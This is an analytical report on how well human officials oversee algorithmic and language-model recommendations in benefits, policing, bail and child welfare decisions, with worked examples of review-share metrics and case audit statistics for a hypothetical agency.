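Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. The result is fairly narrow, because participants could still have relied too much on both.

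The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk model. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade as officials forget the scandal.

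In *'Just like I thought'*, Friso Selten and colleagues gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. This selectivity can protect the public from an absurd recommendation, but it also means that a fair system may do little to correct an officer's prejudice.

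The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

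About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which type of system they had.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. The systems still changed the pattern of discrimination. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, but this preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The fair system did not remove bias based on nationality, and the professionals'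 own preferences influenced their choices as much with software as without it.

The participants had only six facts about each applicant and no legal test to apply, so a benefits official with a full file might well do better. Interviews with 13 of them, however, showed that people put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An official whose agency wants to approve fewer applications may do the same.

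*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that a group can be good at resisting wrong advice and still make poor use of right advice. The experiment compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. That comparison partly depends on how often the advice was right, but it suggests that the cadets' training and experience had not made them more willing to accept good advice.

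### Trials with language models

Most systems in the older studies produced a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, whereas language models produce sentences, which may be more persuasive to an official and may take longer to check. Two trials published in 2026 tested such models with people who work with benefit claims.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits, including SNAP, the American food assistance program, but don't decide claims. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, so they could control how many were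 wrong.

| Share of chatbot suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Caseworkers scored higher with better suggestions, but only up to a point. Those with the best suggestions would have scored at least 96% by copying every one, so their own choices lowered their scores by about 20 percentage points. On difficult questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct averaged 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they still rejected many correct suggestions on questions they probably could not have answered alone.

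Wrong suggestions also reduced accuracy, by two-thirds on the easy questions, where the control group did best. Many caseworkers evidently followed wrong suggestions on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. An agency therefore cannot assume that people will catch the software's simple mistakes and need help only with hard cases.

The chatbot that prompted the study answered about 85% of the questions correctly, which is roughly the level at which caseworkers became less accurate than the suggestions. The groups in the trial were small, and 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. They also asked participants not to consult other sources, which made suggestions harder to check than they would be in an office with a policy manual. In a 14-week pilot of the chatbot in Los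 Angeles, caseworkers tended to use it less over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

The other trial involved officials who decide claims. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool for unemployment insurance adjudicators in Colorado. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, the adjudicator has to send them follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. The researchers then compared questions written for real past claims by the model alone, by adjudicators using the model and by unaided adjudicators. The state's quality assurance staff rated the results.

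Adjudicators liked the tool, and its questions were substantially better than those in the historical files. But adjudicators who used it were neither better nor faster than the unaided group in the same trial. The unaided group apparently also improved on the historical files, perhaps because they knew someone would assess their work. An agency that relied on staff opinion or a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly concluded that the tool worked. The tool may still have made adjudicators more consistent with one another, which would be useful where the result of a claim depends partly on who handles it.

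The Colorado tool also shows why override rates are a poor measure for language models. An adjudicator who keeps seven draft questions, rewrites two and deletes one has neither accepted nor rejected the output. The agency could count the edits, but an adjudicator may change a lot of wording without noticing that the draft omits the most important question.

### Evidence from child welfare and bail

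In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a score for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For part of the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, a technical fault made the tool show incorrect scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

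This is probably the best field evidence that officials can notice software errors during ordinary work. The staff could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's records. They missed some errors, and the study did not establish that each departure was good for the child.

A recommendation can also influence officials without telling them anything new about the case. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay's account of the research, *Who decides?* (2025), explains that judges' decisions changed even when the predictions of risk did not.

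Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the system recommended release. If Albright is right, a judge may follow the software without trusting it, because doing so offers some protection from criticism. Better information about the software's accuracy would not remove that incentive.

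### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green is probably the most forceful critic of relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven called for human involvement to be "meaningful".

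Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion helps little if people use it badly, and Green cites studies in which people rejected accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice. London police officers using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate.

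Calls for meaningful human involvement usually require that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and consider other evidence. Many judges can already disagree with the system, but they tend to override it in harmful ways. Explanations are meant to help reviewers understand the system, but in some experiments they made people trust wrong outputs more. Considering other evidence is difficult because automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. People also give more weight to whatever factor the software highlights, often without realising it.

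Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, because officials and the public assume that a human will catch the errors. The rules can also shift blame onto frontline staff. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no point in using one that may never change any.

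Green proposes requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. If officials needed to override the algorithm often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Later research supports much of this argument. The bail study found that most judges' overrides made outcomes worse, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles both followed wrong suggestions and rejected right ones. The caseworkers were an unreliable safeguard against the system's errors, but on average they still did better with its suggestions than without them, even when the suggestions were often wrong.

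Green's sample does not show how common each kind of policy is. Ten of the 41 documents concern risk assessment tools that were already controversial in the United States. This does not greatly weaken the argument, which rests mainly on research into how people behave. However, that research is biased towards tasks with a measurable right answer. An official deciding whether a sick child was a reasonable excuse has no such answer to work from, and may know something important that no dataset contains.

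A better algorithm cannot always replace human judgement. Some cases are too unusual for anyone to anticipate, and the law can change before the software does. When Australian software cancelled job seekers' payments under an outdated rule, an official reviewing each file might have noticed that nobody had considered the person's circumstances. Green's evidence does not suggest that removing people from such a process would make it safer.

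Some legal scholars question whether accuracy is the right test of human oversight. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that a human may be involved in an automated decision for several reasons, such as to correct errors, to treat the person with dignity or to take responsibility. A claimant may value explaining herself to someone even if that person is no better than software at predicting fraud. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to specify what the human is for, so that it is at least possible to check whether the arrangement works. Johann Laux, writing about the EU's AI Act in 2023, accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes institutional rules that build in distrust of them, such as collective decisions and limited terms.

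These replies weaken the case for abandoning human review, but they give little support to the assumption that having a reviewer is enough to make a system safe. Before the agency relies on its officials to catch mistakes, it should have to show that they can, using evidence such as a trial or a test with planted errors.

### When people catch errors

Officials seem more likely to catch errors when they have independent information, feedback, enough time and relevant training, and when they are not blamed for reasonable overrides. This list comes from comparing different studies, none of which varied all five conditions together, so it is hard to know how much each one matters.

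Independent information has perhaps the clearest support. The Allegheny staff had the caller's account, and the best bail judges seem to have made good use of facts outside the algorithm. But the less accurate judges had the same reports and mostly added noise, so access to more facts is not enough. It may also help if officials form their own view before seeing the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's suggestion better after making a preliminary decision. Britain's benefits department similarly withholds the risk score from staff who check requests for advances.

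Feedback is scarce in most of these jobs. A bail judge never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. A benefits official may hear about a wrong refusal only if the claimant challenges it, so she can make the same mistake for years. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals wanted feedback on their own performance and the software's, and clearer guidance on when to override it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

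Officials also need time to use the information they have. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance on software. In the bail court, hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided from the report before the hearing began. More time might have helped the judges who were looking for relevant facts, but it could equally have let the others dwell longer on irrelevant ones.

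Training has a mixed record. The bail judges had all received training on the scoring system, and most still overrode it badly. The cadets were better than the public at rejecting wrong advice, but training may not be the reason, because the academy selects its students. General warnings about automation bias probably help less than specific information about where a system fails. An official who knows that the software often misreads irregular wages can check those files first.

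The evidence on blame seems contradictory. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility in organisations that use automated systems, notes that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly, which reduces automation bias. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

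One way to reconcile these findings is to distinguish responsibility for the quality of a decision from blame for a bad outcome. An official who must explain how she weighed the evidence has a reason to read the file. If she expects blame only when an override goes wrong, agreeing with the software is safer for her. In the invented agency, an official who grants a claim that the software recommended refusing is answerable if the claim later proves fraudulent. If she accepts a wrong refusal, the claimant may never appeal, and even if he does, she can say that she followed the recommendation. A manager who wants officials to override recommendations they believe are wrong would have to judge both overrides and acceptances by the evidence available at the time.

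## The share of decisions with documented human review

A manager can judge an official's decision by the evidence available at the time only if there is a record of what the official looked at. The documented review share measures how often an agency has such a record:

documented review share = consequential decisions with a record of human review ÷ all consequential decisions

The invented agency issues 30,000 refusals a year and has a review record for 27,000, so its share is 90%. That figure depends heavily on what the agency counts as a consequential decision and what it counts as a record.

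### What goes into the fraction

A grant also has a legal effect, so the invented agency could reasonably argue that all 100,000 of its decisions are consequential. If it counted them all but kept review records only for refusals, its share would fall to 27%. If officials also clicked "reviewed" on each of the 70,000 grants, the share would rise to 97%. A refused claimant could learn little from either figure about how carefully officials treat people like her, so it is better to count refusals separately. A real agency should also include reductions, suspensions and cancellations in that count.

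Reviewers often pay less attention to the people they turn down. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the British regulator's report on recruitment software, describes a manager who sees candidates rated red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though other candidates in the same process get a proper review. A single share of reviewed decisions, calculated across all candidates, would not show this difference.

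Fully automated refusals should stay in the denominator. Suppose the invented agency's software issued 6,000 of the refusals without an official, and officials recorded a review of 21,600 of the other 24,000. The share would be 90% without the automated refusals and 72% with them. Leaving them out would let an agency remove officials from thousands of decisions without changing its share. The agency therefore needs a complete list of its decisions, including those no official handled. The ICO expects organisations to keep a record of all decisions made by an AI system, which would supply much of that list.

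The numerator should include only reviews that took place before the decision took effect, not later reconsiderations. Each decision also needs its own entry. If an official signs a batch of 50 refusals after checking two of them, the agency should count two reviews.

### What a usable record contains

A ticked box marked "reviewed" does not show that anyone reviewed the decision. A more useful record has eight parts, each of which can mislead.

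| Field | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Case and system version | Which software and rules produced the recommendation | Staff change a threshold but keep the old version number |
| Output shown | What the official saw, including any score or warning | The log stores the full output, but the screen showed only "refuse" |
| Evidence opened | Which documents the official had on screen | An official opens every document and reads none |
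| Reviewer and authority | Who reviewed the case, and whether they could change the result | Colleagues share a login, or a manager quietly discourages overrides |
| Start and finish times | The most time the official can have spent | An official leaves the file open over lunch |
| Outcome | What the official decided, and whether the letter matches it | The system fills in the outcome beforehand |
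| Reasons | Which facts the official relied on | An official pastes a standard paragraph or accepts generated text |
| Any departure | Where the official disagreed with the output, and why | An official alters an input until the software gives the result she wants, so no override appears |

Software can fill in most fields of a review record automatically, which makes them harder to fake. But these fields only record activity on a screen, and an official can scroll through a payslip without taking it in. Only the reasons field requires the official to connect the evidence to the result, which an entry like "All evidence considered" fails to do. A useful entry would be "The employer reported the March wages twice, but the claimant is over the limit even if they count once", which another official could check in a few minutes.

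The fields are more useful together. For example, if an official's reasons rely on a doctor's letter that she never opened, she may have copied those reasons from the software.

Under the ICO's *Human review*, a checklist from the regulator's audit materials, organisations should log reviewers' decisions, the considerations behind them and any overrides, with reasons. Reviewers should have a manageable caseload, adequate training and enough independence to influence senior managers. The organisation should also be able to reopen decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. The checklist does not include recording the time spent on each case or the documents opened, though an auditor would need both to test whether a caseload was manageable.

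### From 90% to 54%

The invented agency draws a random sample of 400 from its 27,000 records to estimate how many reflect real review. It first has to define real review. A workable test is whether the official opened the evidence on the main point in dispute, had the power to change the result, and gave a reason that refers to the facts of the case. Two assessors apply the test separately and discuss any record on which they disagree.

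They find real review in 240 of the 400 records, or 60%. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all refusals with documented, real review:

0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

About 54% of refusals, or 16,200 a year, had real review. Another 10,800 have a record but no sign of real review, and 3,000 have no record. With a sample of 400, the margin of error on the 60% is about five percentage points, so the range for the final figure is 50% to 58%.

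The calculation treats the 3,000 refusals without a record as unreviewed, though some officials may have read the file carefully and forgotten to complete the entry. If that happened in all 3,000 cases, the true figure would be 64%. But the agency couldn't prove to a claimant or a court that those reviews took place, so 54% is the fairer figure to publish. The figure doesn't measure whether the reviewed decisions were correct, which would take a separate audit.

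An agency might also want a figure for each team. If the sample contained 40 records from each of ten teams, the margin of error for a single team would be about 15 percentage points either way, too wide to rank the teams. The agency would need larger samples from any team it was worried about.

### Time per case and the Cigna reviews

Assessors can read only a few hundred records, so agencies also need checks that cover every file. The simplest is to measure how long the official spends on each one. If a file contains 12 pages of evidence and the official closed it after 20 seconds, she did not read the evidence.

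An extreme example from the private sector is Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm flagged tests that did not match the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. If a signature counted as a record of review, close to 100% of these rejections would have had documented human review.

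Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to proceed because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, as Courthouse News reports. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). A ruling on whether the reviews were adequate is still far off. Under the timetable both sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they will still be filing briefs in March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

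A very short review of a complicated file is good evidence that nobody considered it, but a long review doesn't prove that someone did, because the official may have left the file open while doing something else. Some short reviews are also adequate, such as checking a birth date against the pension age. An agency should therefore set different minimum times for different kinds of case, and treat a review below the minimum as a reason to look at the file.

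### Copied reasons and override logs

Agencies can also search for identical reasons in different files. Several hundred refusals with the same paragraph, down to the same typing error, suggest that officials pasted it in. However, similar cases may justify similar reasons, and an agency may have asked its staff to use approved wording. The check is weaker when language models draft the reasons, because a model can word each refusal differently even if no official has read the files. It is more revealing to check whether the reasons mention facts that appear in the evidence but not in the software's output.

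Override logs can help identify officials who never disagree. If 50 officials share the invented agency's 31,000 recommended refusals equally, each handles 620 and overrides 20 a year on average. An official is unlikely to have no overrides by chance, though she may handle easier cases. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises a similar view from the British regulator, which wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

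An override log contains little about the files on which officials agreed with the software. In the invented agency, officials agreed with the software on all 30,000 refusals. The 1,000 overrides became grants, so they are not counted in the documented review share. An official could also learn to override a couple of files a month to avoid attention.

### Planted errors

A planted-error test directly measures whether reviewers notice mistakes. The agency takes closed files for which experienced officials agree on the correct result. It adds a realistic error, such as counting the same wages twice, so that the software recommends refusing someone who qualifies. The altered files go into the ordinary queue under fictitious names, and the agency intercepts the decisions before any letter goes out. It should also include files with correct recommendations, because otherwise an official who rejected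 every recommendation would get a perfect score.

Suppose the invented agency plants 200 wrong refusals and 200 correct ones. Officials catch 90 of the wrong refusals, or 45%, and mistakenly change eight of the correct ones to grants. The agency would then know that officials miss more than half of the errors of this kind, however complete its review records are. If they caught most of the double-counted wages but few of the missing medical letters, the agency would also know to cover missing letters in the next training session.

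The regulator's checklist includes a version of this idea, "mystery shopping" exercises in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. The regulator expects organisations to keep an override log, but lists these exercises only as an option to consider. The technical fault in Allegheny County's child welfare tool accidentally tested staff in the same way, and they partly passed.

Planted errors have limits too. The agency can plant only the faults it has thought of, and the most damaging may be ones nobody expected. Officials who recognise a test file will probably take more care with it, and so might officials who start to see more errors than usual. The agency also still needs individual records, because a test measures a group's performance and cannot establish whether an official read a particular claimant's file.

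### What governments publish

Public information about human review comes mostly from organisations describing their own practices. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a British government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. Some 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. These are percentages of organisations, so they do not show what share of decisions was checked.

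The ICO asked employers for evidence, but they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. Its *Key findings* adds that the tension between efficiency and real review was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people.

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems are for government employees to use, so how those employees treat the output matters a great deal. Yet the entries mostly describe technical capabilities and expected savings, and seldom explain how staff learn to interpret results or recognise failures. One border agency tool ranks possible matches and flags travellers, drawing on 28 banks of personal data, but the register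 contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, which they might treat as hints or as instructions to search someone.

Das and colleagues examined what departments disclose, so their findings do not show that officers review flags badly. They also found no entry in the register under the name Chinook, a batch-processing tool that visa officers use. A measure based on the register could therefore miss some of the decisions where the quality of review is most in doubt.

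The United States collects more structured information. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lists 32 fields for federal agencies' inventories of AI uses, of which 23 are general and nine concern risk. The three risk fields closest to human review cover training for the system's operators, a fail-safe to reduce the risk of significant harm, and an appeals process. No field records how many decisions the system influenced or how many a person reviewed.

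AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted the answers for the 445 uses that agencies classed as high-impact.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The blanks overstate how many required answers are missing, because only fully deployed high-impact uses have to answer these questions and the 445 include others. But even among deployed high-impact uses, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about risk. AI Analytics labels the second safeguard "human failsafe", but the budget office's question does not mention a human, so an agency could presumably answer yes because of an automatic shut-off.

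Agencies can also avoid the risk questions by reclassifying a system. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 compliance deadline, and some removed the high-impact label. Agencies listed another 110 uses as systems they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. An agency's record improves if it leaves out difficult cases, as with the invented agency's automated refusals.

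Neither the American nor the Canadian inventory includes the share of decisions with documented human review or the counts needed to calculate it. Agencies could supply those counts in two additional fields, one for the number of consequential decisions a system contributed to in the past year and one for the number of those decisions with a record of human review. An agency that could not fill in the fields would at least have to disclose that.

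### The burden of recording

Officials at a public agency with a fixed budget may object that keeping these records takes time away from claimants. A former Cigna executive who helped create the company's system raised a similar objection to review itself, telling ProPublica that requiring doctors to review each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

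The time needed for documentation depends mostly on who fills in the fields. If officials in the hypothetical agency typed all eight by hand, taking eight minutes per refusal, they would spend 4,000 hours a year on it, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. If they wrote only the reasons and the system recorded the rest, the total would fall to the 1,000 hours estimated earlier. The agency could reduce it further by asking for one sentence on a simple age refusal and a fuller explanation only where an official had to exercise judgement.

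Defensive paperwork is a more serious problem. Officials who expect an audit may write their reasons for the auditor, using safe phrases and listing every document whether or not it mattered. An official might avoid opening a difficult letter because she would then have to explain in the log what she made of it. Long forms make this worse. A narrow question probably helps, such as which piece of evidence counted most in the claimant's favour and why it was not enough, because a stock phrase would rarely answer it.

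Detailed logs also let managers monitor their staff closely. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared. If a benefits agency used review times in the same way, its officials would learn to hurry, and the times would then be useless for checking quality. The agency should keep review times out of individual productivity targets and use them only to choose files for a closer look.

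These are good reasons to keep records short, but not to do without them. An official who reviewed a file properly needs proof if the claimant complains, and a claimant whose file nobody read has few other ways to find out. But the agency should be careful about setting a target. If managers in the invented agency demanded 100%, officials could supply the 3,000 missing records with a click each. The documented review share would rise from 90% to 100%, while the share with real review would stay at 54%.

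## Audit failure rates

Review records can show that an official read a file, but an agency needs an audit to find out whether the refusal was right. The agency usually reports the audit result as the share of items that failed.

Audit failure rates come from two kinds of audit. In a case audit, experienced officials decide a sample of cases again and compare their decisions with the original ones. In a system audit, auditors check a tool against a list of requirements, such as testing for bias and control over who can alter the tool.

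Failure rates from audits of systems can't be compared with those from audits of individual decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch national audit office, found that six of nine government algorithms failed to meet every basic requirement (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). This 67% failure rate counts algorithms rather than wrong decisions. One of the algorithms, which awards housing benefit, had weak general IT controls but may still have calculated nearly every award correctly. Equally, a secure and well-documented system could pass a system audit while applying the wrong rule to thousands of people.

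### Steps in a case audit

Auditors first need to define failure. A decision can have the wrong outcome, the wrong amount, missing reasons or an unlawful process, and it is best to count these separately. If 48 of 400 refusals should have been grants and another 60 reached the right outcome without usable reasons, the agency could accurately publish a failure rate of either 12% or 27%, depending on whether it counts inadequate reasons as failures.

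Discretion makes it harder to define an error. If the law allows two outcomes, an official has not made an error just because the auditor would have chosen the other one. It seems reasonable to fail an outcome only if the evidence and the law did not permit it, but with a standard too deferential to officials, auditors will miss real mistakes.

The agency then draws a random sample from a complete list of decisions, including any that software made alone. Someone outside the audit team removes the original outcome and the software's output from each file, because auditors, like other officials, can lean towards a recommendation. If every file is a refusal, the auditors will know the outcome anyway, so the agency should mix in some grants. Auditors can't assess reasons blind, since a refusal letter reveals the result, but they can record their own decision before they open the letter.

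Two auditors should decide each case independently, and the agency should publish how often they agree. If they often disagree, the failure rate partly depends on who did the audit.

Even careful auditors will miss evidence that never reached the file. If a claimant did not submit a doctor's letter because they did not know it would help, the auditors will probably repeat the official's mistake. They would find a few of these cases if they contacted some of the claimants in the sample.

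### The invented agency's 12%

An audit can estimate how many of the invented agency's refusals were wrong, a number that was assumed in earlier examples. The agency draws 400 of its 30,000 refusals at random and counts only wrong outcomes as failures. Two auditors review each refusal. They both pass 336, both fail 36, and disagree on 28. A third auditor settles the disagreements and fails 12 of them, for a total of 48 failures, or 12% of the sample.

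The two auditors agreed on 93% of the files. That sounds high, but each of them failed 50 files, and two people who failed that many at random would agree about 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

(0.93 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.68

This is fairly good agreement for work that involves judgement, though a third auditor could have put the failure rate anywhere from 9% to 16%, depending on how strict they were.

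A different sample of 400 would also have given a slightly different rate. A 95% Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. For a failure share p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.12 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 9.2% to 15.6%. The best estimate is therefore 3,600 wrong refusals a year, with a range of roughly 2,800 to 4,700. The Wilson method has an advantage when failures are rare. If the auditors had found none, the simplest textbook formula would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 1%.

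A manager who wants a margin of two percentage points either way needs a larger sample:

1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,010 cases

A margin of error of one percentage point would require more than 4,000 cases. If two auditors each spent 45 minutes on every case, they would need a combined total of about 600 hours for 400 cases and about 1,500 hours for 1,010. The required sample size depends very little on how many decisions an agency makes, so audits take up a larger share of staff time at small agencies.

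To save time, an agency might audit only the files that already look suspicious. For example, its software might flag 3,000 refusals because the wage records conflict.

| Refusals in the invented agency | Number | Wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 27,000 | 2,400 | 8.9% |
| All | 30,000 | 3,600 | 12% |

An audit of flagged files alone would find a failure rate of about 40%. Applying that rate to all refusals would give an estimate of 12,000 wrong decisions, more than three times the real number. The audit would also miss two-thirds of the mistakes, because they are in unflagged files. The agency can still sample flagged files at a higher rate, as long as it also samples unflagged files and weights each group's failure rate by the group's size.

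Martin and colleagues similarly recommend that agencies using AI in benefits administration regularly set aside a random sample of outputs for people to check. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that AI tools could continuously evaluate every decision where an agency has staff to review only a small sample. But these tools also make mistakes, and the agency would need people to decide a random sample of cases to find out how many.

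### An accuracy score at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on whether case audits improve decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals in the United States. Its judges decide disputes about veterans' benefits, mostly disability benefits, and a veteran who loses can appeal to a specialist court. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure its accuracy and reduce reversals on appeal.

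The programme selected between 5% and 10% of draft decisions at random. Full-time staff attorneys checked them and, if they found a legal error, wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the Board issued the decision. Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should otherwise have been alike. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this natural experiment to compare outcomes in nearly 600,000 cases. Effective reviews should have led the courts to reverse fewer of the reviewed decisions, but the programme had no appreciable effect on either appeals or reversals.

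The Board nevertheless reported an accuracy rate of 91% to 95% for more than a decade, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). When veterans appealed decisions in which the attorneys had found no error, nearly three-quarters of those decisions came back to the Board.

Such a large gap casts serious doubt on the accuracy score, because the attorneys were supposed to catch legal errors before a court did. But these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the Board's decisions were wrong. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, and a court that sends a case back has not necessarily found that the veteran should win.

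Ho and colleagues argue that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board was measuring its own performance, and the results affected its funding. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered the published score, and they used a very deferential standard to decide what counted as an error. Recording fewer errors also gave the judges fewer chances to correct them. David Ames, a co-author who had run the quality review office, called the score "an essentially arbitrary number". In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. They doubt that either courts or internal management can solve the problem alone, and propose combining outside intervention with better management and oversight by the people affected.

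The measure had improved little by 2023, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined it. Curda (2023) testified in *VA Disability Benefits* that the attorneys looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". They could report an error to the judge only if most of the team and its chief agreed. In fiscal year 2022, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the newer appeals system, a failure rate of 8.1%. The Board reported this as 91.9% accuracy, against a goal of 92%.

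The sampling has no obvious flaw. The Board drew cases at random every month and expected a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points over a year. The score is therefore a precise estimate, but only of how often drafts contained undebatable errors. In the financial years 2019 to 2022, the court sent back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the reasons the Board recorded for this were that it had not adequately explained its findings.

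Board officials replied that the law does not define an adequate explanation, so the court has broad freedom to send cases back. They added that many cases return by agreement between the parties, without a judge examining them. These are fair points, although court officials told the auditors that such agreements generally involve an admitted error or a need for more information. The Board had not analysed why cases were returned, so it could not show how many of the returns were its own fault.

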